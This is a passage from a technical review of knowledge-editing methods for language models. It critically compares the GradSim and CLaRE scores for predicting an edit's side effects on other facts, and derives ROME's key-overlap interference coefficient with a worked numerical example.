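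In over-ripple errors, the model gives the edit's new answer to a different question. Asked what language DiCaprio speaks, it answers "Syria" instead of "Arabic". Qin and colleagues compared the gradient of "Syria" after the citizenship prompt with the gradients of both possible answers after the language prompt. The similarity was much higher for "Syria" than for "Arabic". The low score for the correct answer and the high score for the wrong one thus together explain the error. The same comparison might help predict side effects. For a control fact such as the name of DiCaprio's mother, one could compute the score for "Syria" as her name to see whether the model is likely to give that answer. Standard GradSim could miss this because it uses only the fact's own answer.

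The results on cross-lingual transfer fit the abstract best. Qin and colleagues edited facts in one language and tested them in the other, using Baichuan, a bilingual Chinese and English model. The edited model rarely gave the new answer in the second language, and GradSim between the two versions of a fact was mostly close to zero. Low similarity and low propagation occur together here, but because nearly all the scores are low, the result doesn't show whether GradSim predicts which facts will transfer.

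Shared wording would explain all three cases. The negated prompt has the same subject and the same new answer as the edit. In the over-ripple case, the wrong answer is the same word as the edit's answer, so both gradients raise the score of the same output token, whereas "Arabic" is a different token. A Chinese prompt and its English translation share almost no tokens, though they express the same fact. If so, GradSim depends much more on overlap in words and answers than on what follows from the edit.

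### Facts that should have stayed the same

The main results exclude RippleEdits' two tests for side effects, preservation and relation specificity. In an appendix, Qin and colleagues plotted GradSim against the change in log-probability on these tests and found no significant correlation. They take this to confirm that GradSim is relevant specifically where an edit should change a fact.

The facts in these tests seem to have changed too much for that reading to make sense. The axis for the plotted changes runs from about −5 to 15, and a change of −5 makes an answer about 150 times less likely. Cohen and colleagues' results for the same benchmark also indicate heavy damage. After ROME edits to popular subjects, accuracy on relation specificity was only 18.5 percent for GPT-2 XL and 20.6 percent for LLaMA-7B, even though they counted only questions that the model had answered correctly before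 the edit. Since there were plenty of side effects to predict, the more natural reading is that GradSim failed to predict them.

The result also counts against the hypothesis behind the score. If gradient similarity makes facts change together, it should do so for control facts too, because the formula doesn't depend on whether a fact ought to change. Qin and colleagues themselves expected facts stored in similar places to affect each other "even if logically unrelated or contradictory".

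This null result calls for some caution because the appendix gives no coefficient, number of points or statistical test, so the correlation could be weak instead of zero. Also, a significant correlation on one set of tests and a non-significant one on another do not establish that the two correlations differ. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, describe inferring a difference this way as a very common error and recommend comparing the two correlations directly. They also warn against counting related measurements as independent, which applies here because each popular edit has about eight "no change" questions, all affected by the same change to the weights.

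The scores in the appendix also cover a narrower range, from about −0.25 to 0.5, compared with 0 to 1 for the propagation tests plotted beside them. A narrower range usually lowers a correlation. But if the relationship were linear with the same scatter around the line, halving the spread of the scores would lower a correlation of 0.8 only to about 0.55. The range alone would not explain why the relationship disappears, unless the correlation on the propagation tests came largely from the gap between the two clusters. Geometrically, there is also the least reason to expect two facts to respond alike when their score is below 0.5.

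Another possibility is that GradSim predicts the size of a side effect but not its direction. Qin and colleagues used the signed change in log-probability, so their correlation would be near zero if high-scoring facts had large changes that were upward about as often as downward. Some evidence supports this explanation. Baser and colleagues later used the absolute change on control facts and found Spearman correlations between 0.31 and 0.60. But direction matters for preventing damage, because a correct answer that becomes more likely is rarely a problem.

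Later work has mostly treated GradSim as a score for wanted changes. *ChainEdit* (2025), which proposes a method for improving propagation, describes GradSim as an analysis of beneficial ripple effects and contrasts it with research on harmful ones. Huang and colleagues grouped edits to GPT-J by the gradient similarity between each edit and its neighbouring facts. For most of the five editing methods they tested, greater similarity went with more propagation, but its association with damage to facts that should have stayed the same was weaker.

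## Tests on facts that an edit should leave alone

Qin and colleagues' null result covers only facts about the edited subject. Baser and colleagues ran a broader test, with control facts from a corpus that covers thousands of subjects. Their paper is the main source of the claim that GradSim correlates poorly with side effects, but their results show mostly moderate correlations. In the introduction, they write that gradient similarity "poorly correlates with inter-domain ripple effects", meaning changes to facts in a different field from the edit.

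### The CLaRE score

Baser and colleagues proposed their own score, CLaRE (Critical Layer Representation Entanglement), as an alternative to GradSim. It compares two facts' hidden states instead of their gradients:

$$\text{CLaRE}(x, y) = \cos\big(h^{L}_x,\ h^{L}_y\big)$$

Here $h^{L}_x$ is the hidden state after layer *L* at the last token of the subject's name, when the model processes the prompt for *x*. Causal tracing, Meng and colleagues' method of adding noise and restoring hidden states, identifies a band of critical middle layers where the model recalls facts. *L* is the last layer in that band, which is layer 18 in GPT-2 XL and layer 9 in GPT-J and Llama 3. For models without causal tracing results, a layer about a third of the way up works nearly as well. In the three models tested, using that layer gave a correlation with side effects within 1.5 percentage points of the best layer's.

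The score doesn't depend on either fact's answer. It also doesn't depend on any word after the subject's name, because these models compute a token's hidden state only from that token and the ones before it.

### Correlations with the size of side effects

The corpus contains 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects, in 212 prompt formats. Baser and colleagues took the facts from the RippleEdits, MQuAKE and Know-MRI collections. They selected 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and a control fact for each of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They made the edits with ROME, MEMIT and three later methods of the same family (PRUNE, RECT and AlphaEdit).

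They measured the effect on each control fact in two ways. One is the absolute change in the log-probability of its original answer. The other is the ℓ2 logit shift. Logits are the raw token scores that a model converts to probabilities, and the shift is the length of the difference between the logits before and after the edit:

$$\big\| f_{\theta'}(q_y) - f_{\theta}(q_y) \big\|_2$$

Both measures are unsigned, so a control fact whose answer becomes more likely counts the same as one whose answer becomes less likely.

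The table gives the range of Spearman correlations over the five editors.

| Model | Outcome | GradSim | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Change in log-probability | 0.51 to 0.60 | 0.80 to 0.85 |
| GPT-J | Logit shift | 0.63 to 0.69 | 0.86 to 0.92 |
| GPT-2 XL | Change in log-probability | 0.53 to 0.56 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| GPT-2 XL | Logit shift | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.85 to 0.92 |
| Llama 3 | Change in log-probability | 0.31 to 0.47 | 0.70 to 0.80 |
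| Llama 3 | Logit shift | 0.39 to 0.47 | 0.80 to 0.88 |

GradSim's correlations average 0.53, and none is near zero. CLaRE's average 0.83. If the data are roughly bell-shaped, ranking two control facts by GradSim would identify the more affected one about 68 percent of the time, compared with about 82 percent for CLaRE. "Poorly" is a fair description only in comparison with CLaRE, or perhaps for the lowest values on Llama 3. Baser and colleagues call GradSim's correlation moderate in their results section.

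The paper reports that CLaRE improves on GradSim by an average of 62.2 percent. The improvement is 40.8 percent on GPT-J, 53.1 percent on GPT-2 XL and 92.7 percent on Llama 3 (the paper's text swaps the first two figures). Percentages exaggerate the advantage where GradSim does worst. For ROME on Llama 3, for instance, a rise in correlation from 0.31 to 0.71 counts as a 129 percent improvement. The coefficients themselves differ by about 0.31 on average, which is still large.

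The logit shift is the less natural test for GradSim. Adding 0.1 to every logit in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens produces a shift of about 22 but leaves all probabilities unchanged. GradSim compares gradients of probabilities, so it cannot detect such a change. This seems to have mattered little in practice, since on GPT-J GradSim correlated better with the logit shift than with the change in log-probability.

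### The 0.7 threshold

Baser and colleagues also plotted the changes in many control facts after a single edit. For every model and editor, facts with a CLaRE score below about 0.7 barely changed, and above 0.7 the changes rose steeply. They suggest this may be a geometric boundary, since a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, but say it needs further investigation.

A single threshold for all models seems unlikely. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have cosines close to zero, but most pairs of facts in the corpus score between 0.2 and 0.6. The hidden states therefore seem to share a component that raises all the scores, and its size probably differs between models. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship has the most scores above 0.7, with 1,257 other facts, or 11 percent of the corpus. In Llama 3, the name of Poland's head of government has the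 most, with only 89. Baser and colleagues list these other facts as ones that the edit "affects", but the counts come from CLaRE scores, not actual edits.

A high score also doesn't guarantee a large change. Baser and colleagues give six examples of pairs that scored between 0.79 and 0.93 and that they describe as changing minimally, but the description fits only one. When they edited GPT-2 XL to make London the capital of Denmark, the log-probability of Stockholm as the capital of Sweden changed by 0.07, or about 7 percent in probability. In the other five pairs, the log-probability changed by between 1.03 and 2.12. If these changes were decreases, an answer with a probability of 0.9 would drop to between 0.32 and 0.11.

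They add that the changes vary more as the score rises, while low-scoring facts almost never change much. This suggests that CLaRE is better at identifying facts that are safe from an edit than at identifying which high-scoring facts will be damaged.

### Problems with the comparison

Several features of the design make the coefficients hard to take at face value. The objections here come from analyzing the published methods and numbers, and no independent group appears to have repeated the comparison.

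Baser and colleagues chose the 1,000 pairs to cover a broad range of logit shifts, which they had measured in a trial with AlphaEdit. Most pairs in the corpus probably change very little, since most score below 0.7. A sample spread across the outcomes would then contain far more large changes than a random sample, and this raises correlations. Suppose a score has a linear relationship with the outcome and a correlation of *r* among random pairs, and the selection multiplies the spread of the outcome by *k*. The correlation in the selected sample is then

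$$r_{\text{selected}} = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1 + (k^2 - 1)\,r^2}}$$

If the spread triples (*k* = 3), a correlation of 0.2 becomes 0.52 and a correlation of 0.4 becomes 0.79. These results are close to the averages for GradSim and CLaRE, though the actual value of *k* is unknown. The selection can't easily explain why CLaRE did better, because the formula raises both correlations and keeps their order. But neither score's coefficient applies to control facts picked at random. For those facts, GradSim's correlation could be low enough to be called poor.

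GradSim can also correlate poorly with the size of side effects because its scores can be negative. A strongly negative score predicts a large change, just as a strongly positive one does. Suppose three control facts have gradient cosines of −0.4, 0.05 and 0.3 with the edit, and their log-probabilities change in exactly those proportions. The fact at −0.4 changes most but has the lowest score. Even though GradSim predicted every change perfectly, the Spearman correlation between its scores and the absolute changes is −0.5.

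Ranking by the absolute value of the cosine would avoid this problem, and theory also supports it for a simple linear memory of keys and values. *TANSAR* (2026) proves that deleting one association from such a memory causes a relative change in another equal to the absolute cosine between their keys, if all associations have equal strength and the outputs have a length of about one.

The mismatch probably hurts CLaRE less, because few pairs of hidden states in GPT-J or Llama 3 have negative cosines, though GPT-2 XL has a group of pairs near −0.35. The effect on GradSim depends on how many gradient cosines were negative. Some may well have been, since Qin and colleagues found negative scores for facts that should stay the same.

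### Facts that share a subject

The most serious doubt about CLaRE is that it may partly detect whether two facts have the same subject. For example, the prompts "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of" and "Leonardo DiCaprio speaks" are identical up to the end of his name, so the hidden state there is the same and their CLaRE score is exactly 1. If the relation comes before the name, as in many of the corpus's prompts, the score can be lower but is still likely to be high.

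Editing one fact is also especially likely to disrupt other facts about the same subject. Duan, Duan and colleagues used MEMIT to make two edits to GPT-J (*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, 2025). When both edits concerned the same subject, the cosine between their keys was close to 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed. A score that only recognised repeated names could therefore correlate with side effects.

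How much this matters depends on how many such pairs are in the sample. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, found a related pattern after fine-tuning in about 139,000 pairs of an updated fact and a nearby fact that the model had answered correctly before the update. When the names of the two entities were almost the same, the nearby answer became wrong in 63.5 percent of cases, compared with about 35 percent when the names were very different. But pairs with almost identical names made up less than 1 percent of the total, so the overall correlation between name similarity and damage was only 0.05. A sample with many more of these pairs would have shown a higher correlation. Baser and colleagues' sample may have this problem, because selecting for large changes tends to bring in more facts about the edited subject.

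They report no separate correlation for pairs with different subjects, though their maps of high-scoring facts provide some indirect evidence. In one GPT-J cluster of 1,149 facts, 87.9 percent of the links above 0.7 connect different subjects, so the score clearly responds to more than a repeated name. In a GPT-2 XL cluster of 54 facts, the figure is only 29.4 percent. These links show which facts have similar hidden states, not which facts an edit changed. Supporting the claim about "inter-domain" effects would require a correlation for pairs from different domains.

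### Two sets of results for Llama 3

The paper's own numbers also disagree. In a separate analysis, Baser and colleagues computed CLaRE at every layer to find which one best predicted the logit shift. They say they used the same models, editors and pairs as in the main comparison, so the values at layer *L* should match the main results. For Llama 3 they are much lower:

| Editor | CLaRE, main comparison | CLaRE, layer analysis | GradSim |
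|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| MEMIT | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| PRUNE | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| RECT | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| ROME | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.39 |

The paper doesn't explain the difference. If the lower values are right, CLaRE's average lead over GradSim on Llama 3 falls from 0.41 to 0.21, and its improvement falls from about 94 percent to 48 percent. CLaRE would still be ahead with every editor. The two sets of values are closer for GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, but they still differ by as much as 0.11.

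So CLaRE probably predicts the size of side effects better than GradSim on these samples, but by an uncertain margin. It is still unclear how well either score works for unrelated subjects.

### Other evidence that similar hidden states lead to damage

Two studies with different methods support the idea behind CLaRE. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) tested edits in a model with a separate memory, where an edit can rewrite a single row. Among facts that used the same part of the memory as the edited fact, the rate of unwanted changes rose with the cosine between hidden states, from about 5 percent for cosines below 0.2 to 21 percent between 0.2 and 0.4 and 50 percent between 0.4 and 0.6. Unrelated facts picked at random hardly changed. In that model, at least, substantial damage began well below a cosine of 0.7.

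Baser and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation can't show that similar representations cause the damage. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. Unlearning methods try to remove a whole domain of knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. Wybitul and colleagues trained six models that differed in how far the training separated the domain to be forgotten from the domain to be kept, then applied three unlearning methods to each. For the same amount of forgetting, the most separated models lost about four times less of the domain to be kept under two methods, and 1.3 times less under the third. Since only the models varied, this is good evidence of a causal effect, though for broad domains and not individual facts.

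### Gradients, keys and damage near the edit

Huang and colleagues compared gradient similarity with other measures on facts close to each edit. They used their GPT-J edits, which they made one at a time with five editors (ROME, MEMIT, PMET, AlphaEdit and GLAME). For each edit, they calculated a positive ripple rate and a negative ripple rate. The positive rate is the percentage of facts that should change that changed correctly, and the negative rate is the percentage of facts that should stay the same that went from right to wrong.

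They compared these rates with three measures taken from the unedited model. Gradient similarity was the cosine between the gradients of two facts' log-probabilities, as in GradSim, but only for the parameters of the edited layer. Key overlap was the raw cosine between two facts' keys at that layer. The density of the preserved facts measured how tightly their keys cluster together:

$$\lambda = \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \big\| k_j - \bar{k} \big\|^2 \right)^{-1}$$

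where $k_1, \ldots, k_N$ are the keys of the preserved facts and $\bar{k}$ is their mean. The value is large when the keys are close together.

For gradient similarity and key overlap, Huang and colleagues averaged each edit's scores with its neighbouring facts. They used the neighbours that should change when studying propagation, and those that should stay the same when studying damage. They then ranked the edits by this average, split them into three equal groups, and compared the mean rate in each group. For density, they ranked the edits by λ directly. They used the same groups for all five editors, which makes the results easier to compare.

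| Measure | Association with propagation | Association with damage |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Rises for most editors | Weaker than for propagation |
| Key overlap | Highest at moderate overlap | Rises with overlap |
| Density of preserved facts | No comparable gain | Rises with density, the clearest pattern |

The result for gradient similarity fits what Qin and colleagues found with a different measure of change. Huang and colleagues also left out the gradient entries for parameters that an edit never touches, and the association with damage was still the weaker one. Those entries alone therefore don't explain why GradSim correlates poorly with side effects.

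Key overlap helps propagation only up to a point, probably because the related facts need different new answers. When two keys are nearly identical, a single matrix can't easily map them to values as different as those for "Arabic" (DiCaprio's new language) and "Syrian pound" (his new currency). Preserved facts have no such optimal level of overlap, since any change in what the matrix returns for them is unwanted.

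The tercile design shows which edits do more damage on average, but not which facts a given edit will damage. Averaging can also hide strong relationships. If an edit has gradient cosines of 0.5 with two preserved facts and −0.5 with two others, the average is zero, the same as for an edit with no similarity to any of them. This could make the association between gradient similarity and damage look weaker than it is. Huang and colleagues give no correlation coefficients, so it is hard to say how much weaker. They describe all the patterns as correlational.

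They used the findings to design an editing method that limits how far each edit may change the matrix's output. The limit is stricter when the edited fact's key overlaps with a preserved key, as measured by the absolute cosine between them. They left out gradient similarity, arguing that it depends on the layer, the objective and the editor. On Llama 3, removing the limit lowered scores on RippleEdits' two tests for side effects by 16.3 and 19.2 points, but propagation scores by less than 2 points. This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that restraining an edit protects other facts, but it is weaker evidence about key overlap, because the test removed the whole limit and not just the part that depends on the keys.

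The density result also suggests that some facts are fragile for reasons beyond their similarity to a particular edit. Zhang and colleagues found another example when they fine-tuned four models, with between 2 and 31 billion parameters, on altered facts such as Lyon being the capital of France. They counted how many facts in a large database had each answer, and found that facts with common answers were more likely to become wrong in all four models, even when the altered fact was rare. The cosine between two facts doesn't separately measure how fragile either one is, so a better predictor might combine the cosine with a measure of fragility.

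### How the measure of damage affects the result

Any correlation with side effects also depends on how researchers measure them. In many editing papers, researchers check whether the model still gives a fixed correct answer to unrelated questions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, identify three problems with this. The model may have been unable to give the answer even before the edit, it may word a correct answer differently ("MIT" instead of "Massachusetts Institute of Technology"), and a right-or-wrong score misses smaller changes.

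Liu and colleagues sampled 2,000 questions from the side-effect tests of ZsRE, a widely used dataset, and found that the unedited Llama 3 gave answers consistent with the dataset's only about 33 percent of the time. Even for those questions, its predictions matched the expected wording exactly just 0.5 percent of the time.

They proposed instead comparing the model's predictions before and after an edit. One measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model gives every next token the same probability as before and grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. A simpler measure is the share of the *k* most likely next tokens that stay the same.

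To compare the measures, Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 with MEMIT and varied the strength of the term that protects other knowledge. One standard test checks whether the model still finds the correct answer more likely than the edit's new answer. When they weakened the protection by a factor of 10,000, the score on this test fell only from 89.7 to 87.1 percent, while the share of prompts whose most likely next token stayed the same fell from 95.4 to 74.1 percent. They also ranked ten editing methods on each of two datasets. The standard tests gave almost unrelated rankings on the two datasets, with an average Kendall correlation (another rank correlation, also from −1 to 1) of 0.10, compared with 0.82 for the new measures.

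Broad tests of knowledge are even less sensitive to side effects. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) found that none of the editors it tested lowered Llama 3's score by more than 1.17 percentage points on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The differences between editors were much clearer on questions written to detect side effects.

Noise in measured damage limits how well any score can correlate with it. If only a quarter of the variation in measured damage reflects real differences between facts, even a score that predicted those differences perfectly would have a correlation of just 0.5. Noise may have weakened the patterns Huang and colleagues found, because their negative ripple rate counts only changes from right to wrong. It wouldn't explain why gradient similarity did worse than key overlap, since they measured damage the same way for both.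 Nor does it easily explain the null result of Qin and colleagues, who used a continuous change in log-probability.

Baser and colleagues' measures are also continuous, and they compare the model before and after the edit, as Liu and colleagues recommend. But a change in a model's predictions isn't always damage. The most likely next token may change from the answer to "the", with the same answer following it. And if the model gave the correct answer a probability of only 0.001 before the edit, a fall to 0.0001 is a large change in log-probability even though the model has lost almost nothing.

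## Why an edit's side effects depart from gradient similarity

GradSim estimates what would happen to a control fact if an edit were a small gradient step. ROME and the editors based on it solve an equation for one MLP matrix instead of taking gradient steps on the weights. The solution shows that how much an edit disturbs any other fact depends on how much the two facts' keys overlap. The disturbance can be large even when the facts' gradients are perpendicular.

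### The ROME update

Let *W* be the output matrix of the edited MLP, $k_x$ the edited fact's key, and $v_x^*$ the new value that the matrix should return for it. Meng and colleagues assume that training has already fitted *W* to a large set of keys and values. If the columns of *K* are those keys and the columns of *V* are their values, then *W* makes the total squared error ‖*WK* − *V*‖² as small as possible, which implies

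$$W K K^{\top} = V K^{\top}$$

They then look for a matrix Ŵ that keeps the same error as small as possible while returning exactly $v_x^*$ for $k_x$. Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for such constrained problems, give

$$\hat{W} K K^{\top} = V K^{\top} + \Lambda k_x^{\top}$$

where Λ is an unknown vector. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes *V*. With *C* = *KK*ᵀ, this leaves

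$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_x)^{\top}$$

The condition $\hat{W}k_x = v_x^*$ then determines Λ:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_x^* - W k_x}{k_x^{\top} C^{-1} k_x}$$

The numerator is the edit's residual, *r*, the difference between the new value and the one the matrix returned before.

*C* is the covariance matrix of the keys (without subtracting their mean). Meng and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 keys, taken from all kinds of tokens, not only names, in random Wikipedia articles. Multiplying by the inverse of *C* steers the update away from directions that many keys share. Ŵ causes the smallest total squared change in the sampled keys' values of any matrix that returns the new value for $k_x$. This limits the average change across keys, but any one control fact can still change a great deal.

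### How the edit reaches a control fact

For a control fact with key $k_y$, the matrix used to return $Wk_y$ and now returns $\hat{W}k_y$. Substituting the update gives the difference:

$$\hat{W}k_y - Wk_y = p(k_x, k_y)\; r, \qquad p(k_x, k_y) = \frac{k_x^{\top} C^{-1} k_y}{k_x^{\top} C^{-1} k_x}$$

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derived this interference coefficient, *p*, in *Knowledge in Superposition*. It measures key overlap, corrected for the covariance. When *p* is 0, the control fact's value doesn't move. When *p* is 1, it moves by the whole residual, as far as the edited fact's value does. When *p* is negative, it moves in the opposite direction.

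Since *r* is the same for every control fact, the size of *p* alone determines which values move furthest. The formula doesn't include the control fact's answer or gradient. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reaches a similar result for fine-tuning in a simple linear memory. There, the new answer determines how strong the disturbance is, and the overlap between keys determines which stored facts it affects.

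The coefficient has the same form as the ratio Charpiat and colleagues defined for gradients, but it uses corrected keys instead. It is therefore also asymmetric, so an edit to *x* can disturb *y* more than an edit to *y* disturbs *x*.

Prompts that begin with the same subject share a key at the end of its name, so an edit to DiCaprio's citizenship shifts the value for "Leonardo DiCaprio speaks" by roughly the whole residual. (The coefficient isn't exactly 1, because ROME averages its key over several texts.)

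Other editors in the family lead to similar formulas. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, give MEMIT's update rule, and Huang and colleagues give AlphaEdit's. For a single edit to a single layer, both again shift the control fact's value by a multiple of the residual:

| Editor | Coefficient that multiplies the residual |
|---|---|
| ROME | $k_x^{\top}C^{-1}k_y \,/\, (k_x^{\top}C^{-1}k_x)$ |
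| MEMIT | $k_x^{\top}C^{-1}k_y \,/\, (1 + k_x^{\top}C^{-1}k_x)$ |
| AlphaEdit | $k_x^{\top}\Pi k_y \,/\, (1 + k_x^{\top}\Pi k_x)$ |

In AlphaEdit, the matrix Π removes the directions occupied by a sample of keys that the editor must preserve. The ranking of control facts is the same under MEMIT as under ROME, because the denominator is the same for every control fact. AlphaEdit's ranking can differ, but it still depends only on keys.

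These formulas describe one token in one layer. The edited matrix also processes all the other tokens in the control prompt, each with its own coefficient, and later layers transform the results.

The shifts from successive edits add up. Hu and colleagues argue that the total grows linearly until the model fails, and that this explains why dozens or hundreds of edits can make a model unusable. But they found that the coefficients average about zero. If positive and negative shifts partly cancel and the residuals point in unrelated directions, the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of edits. A hundred edits would then move a value about 10 times as far as one edit, rather than 100 times.

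### The gradient of the same matrix

The gradient with respect to *W* also has a simple form. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) summarises it as "gradient = error × input", and *Low-Rank Learning by Design* (2024) writes it for a whole layer as an outer product, meaning a column vector times a row vector. Here the input is the key. If $\delta_y$ is the error signal at the matrix's output, then at a single token

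$$\nabla_W \log P(y) = \delta_y\, k_y^{\top}$$

The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the *i*-th entry of $\delta_y$ times the *j*-th entry of $k_y$. To take the inner product of two such gradients, one multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and the sum splits into two factors:

$$\sum_{i,j} \delta_{x,i}\,k_{x,j}\;\delta_{y,i}\,k_{y,j} = (\delta_x \cdot \delta_y)\,(k_x \cdot k_y)$$

Dividing the gradients' dot product by the product of their lengths gives GradSim. For one matrix at one token, this is the cosine between the error signals times the cosine between the keys, so it is zero if either cosine is zero.

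Charpiat and colleagues describe the gradient of a whole network as a list of activations, each multiplied by its potential effect on the output. They contrast the resulting similarity with measures that compare activations using fixed weights. CLaRE and key overlap are closer to those measures, since they compare what the network computes for two prompts without accounting for how the answers depend on those computations.

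For a full prompt, the gradient adds up the contributions of all the tokens. The inner product then includes a term for every pair of tokens, one from each prompt:

$$\sum_{s,t} (\delta_{x,s} \cdot \delta_{y,t})\,(k_{x,s} \cdot k_{y,t})$$

For two prompts of eight tokens each, the gradient dot product for each weight matrix is a sum of 64 terms, one for each pair of tokens. Even if the term for the last tokens of the two subjects' names is large, the other terms could cancel it or make it a small part of the sum.

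One can now compare the two estimates for the control fact's log-probability. The error signal $\delta_y$ returns at this point, because it determines how a small shift in the value affects the answer. For a gradient step on *W* and for a ROME edit, the first-order changes at one token are

$$\text{gradient step: } \eta\,(k_x \cdot k_y)\,(\delta_x \cdot \delta_y) \qquad\qquad \text{ROME: } p(k_x, k_y)\,(r \cdot \delta_y)$$

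They would be proportional if the residual pointed along $\delta_x$ and *C* treated all directions equally. In practice neither condition holds.

### A worked example

Suppose keys and values have only two entries each, and take

- $k_x$ = (1, 0) and $k_y$ = (0.8, 0.6) as the keys,
- $\delta_x$ = (1, 0) and $\delta_y$ = (0, 1) as the error signals,
- *r* = (2, 1) as the edit's residual.

The keys have a cosine of 0.8, but the error signals are perpendicular, so GradSim is 0 × 0.8 = 0. The table shows what a ROME edit does to the control fact for two choices of *C*.

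| | *C* is the identity matrix | *C* has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GradSim | 0 | 0 |
| Corrected key overlap, *p* | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Shift in the control fact's value | (1.6, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.2) |
| First-order change in its log-probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In the first case, the control fact's answer becomes about 2.2 times more likely, although GradSim predicts no change. If the residual were (2, −1), the answer's log-probability would fall by 0.8, which cuts its probability by more than half. GradSim would still be zero, because it doesn't use the residual.

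The second case shows the effect of the covariance. The inverse of *C* has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), so $C^{-1}k_x$ is (1, −1). Its inner product with $k_y$ is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and with $k_x$ is 1, so their ratio *p* is 0.2. An edit to *y* would shift *x* by 0.5 times the edit's residual.

The correction can also create interference. A third fact with the key (0, 1) is orthogonal to $k_x$, but with the second *C* its coefficient is −1, so the edit moves its value by the full residual in the opposite direction. The raw cosine between keys therefore only roughly predicts how ROME will affect other facts.

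### Key overlap in real models

Hu and colleagues measured the coefficient *p* for every pair among 128 facts in 11 models, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. In every layer of every model, *p* was clearly different from zero for some pairs of different facts. Most coefficients were close to zero, but a few were very large. A typical edit should therefore barely affect most facts but strongly disturb a few.

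They also report that overlap declines with size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, and that it is lower in early layers than in late ones. They base this on the coefficients' kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with its spread. Kurtosis is an awkward measure of overlap, since halving every coefficient would reduce the overlap but leave the kurtosis unchanged. Their maps of the coefficients support the decline with size more directly, because larger models' maps have visibly fewer large entries.

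The most extreme pairs come from the first layer. For Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, *p* was above 0.95 in four models and 1.00 in GPT-J. When Hu and colleagues edited Mayakovsky's native language to French, the model also gave French for Bukovsky. In GPT-J's first layer, *p* was also 1.00 for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". Shared spelling explains these values more simply than a close relation between the facts, which is what Hu and colleagues suggest. GPT-J's first MLP runs in parallel with attention, so its key depends only on the current token. Both surnames end in "ovsky" and both system names end in ".1", so each pair probably shares its last token and hence its key. ROME normally edits a middle layer, where the key also contains information from earlier tokens, so these cases exaggerate the usual risk.

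Apart from such case studies, Hu and colleagues measured only overlap. Their results show that this condition for side effects is common, but not how well *p* predicts which answers an edit will change.

It is also unclear how much the covariance correction matters. In the last layers of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, Hu and colleagues found that corrected keys were mostly close to perpendicular, while raw keys showed no such tendency. But in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, Liu, Si and colleagues found that raw keys of different subjects were already nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.04. The results may differ because of the choice of layer, since editors like those Liu, Si and colleagues studied change layers in the first half of the network.

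Liu, Si and colleagues argue that the correction is unnecessary and even harmful. They edited several facts about one subject, then prompted for them with statements, questions and instructions. The keys for the different wordings had raw cosines of 0.88 to 0.92, but the shift produced by the edit differed between wordings by an average distance of 26.1. Replacing *C* with the identity matrix reduced that distance to 17.4. The inverse covariance magnifies small differences between keys, as it did in the worked example, where it lowered the overlap from 0.8 to 0.2. A lower overlap reduces an edit's effect on a control fact, but it also makes the edit less likely to carry over to a reworded prompt.

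An average cosine of 0.04 doesn't prove that the correction is redundant, though. Hu and colleagues' distributions suggest that a few pairs with high overlap cause much of the interference, and an average gives little information about those pairs.

The same experiments include a real case like the worked example. Liu, Si and colleagues compared the gradients for pairs of edits to different relations of one subject, such as a company's chief executive and its headquarters, and found an average cosine of only 0.04 to 0.08. These appear to be gradients with respect to the value, that is, error signals. The two facts have nearly the same key, so GradSim at that matrix would also be below 0.1, while *p* would be close to 1. However, the experiments edited both facts in each pair and used the gradients of the new answers. They therefore confirm the geometry but not the resulting side effects on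 unedited facts.

### Edits in models with controlled knowledge

Nobody knows exactly which facts an ordinary language model has stored during training. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, avoided this problem by training models on invented facts. They created 200 entities and 50 relations, each with five interchangeable names, and linked the entities at random. They built one set of facts in which every pair of entities was equally likely to be linked, and another in which a few entities had very many links, as in real databases. Each fact was a sequence of three tokens for its subject, relation and object. The models used the GPT-2 architecture with 6, 12 or 24 layers and learned about 99 percent of the facts. Takahashi and colleagues then used ROME to edit the first layer's MLP.

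Facts with the same relation as the edited one but a different subject kept their answers at least 99 percent of the time in all six models, while facts with the same subject kept them only 17 to 57 percent of the time. The formula for *p* predicts this difference, because facts about the same subject share a key and facts that share only a relation don't.

The size of the shift doesn't fully explain an edit's side effects. Takahashi and colleagues calculated how much each edit changed the matrix's output for other facts, a quantity equal to *p* times the length of the residual. In one 6-layer model it averaged 19.2 for facts with the same subject and 3.8 for facts with the same relation. In one 24-layer model the averages were much closer, at 5.9 and 4.7, yet facts with the same subject kept their answers 17 percent of the time and facts with the same relation 99.8 percent. The effect of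 a shift also depends on its direction and on how easily each answer changes.

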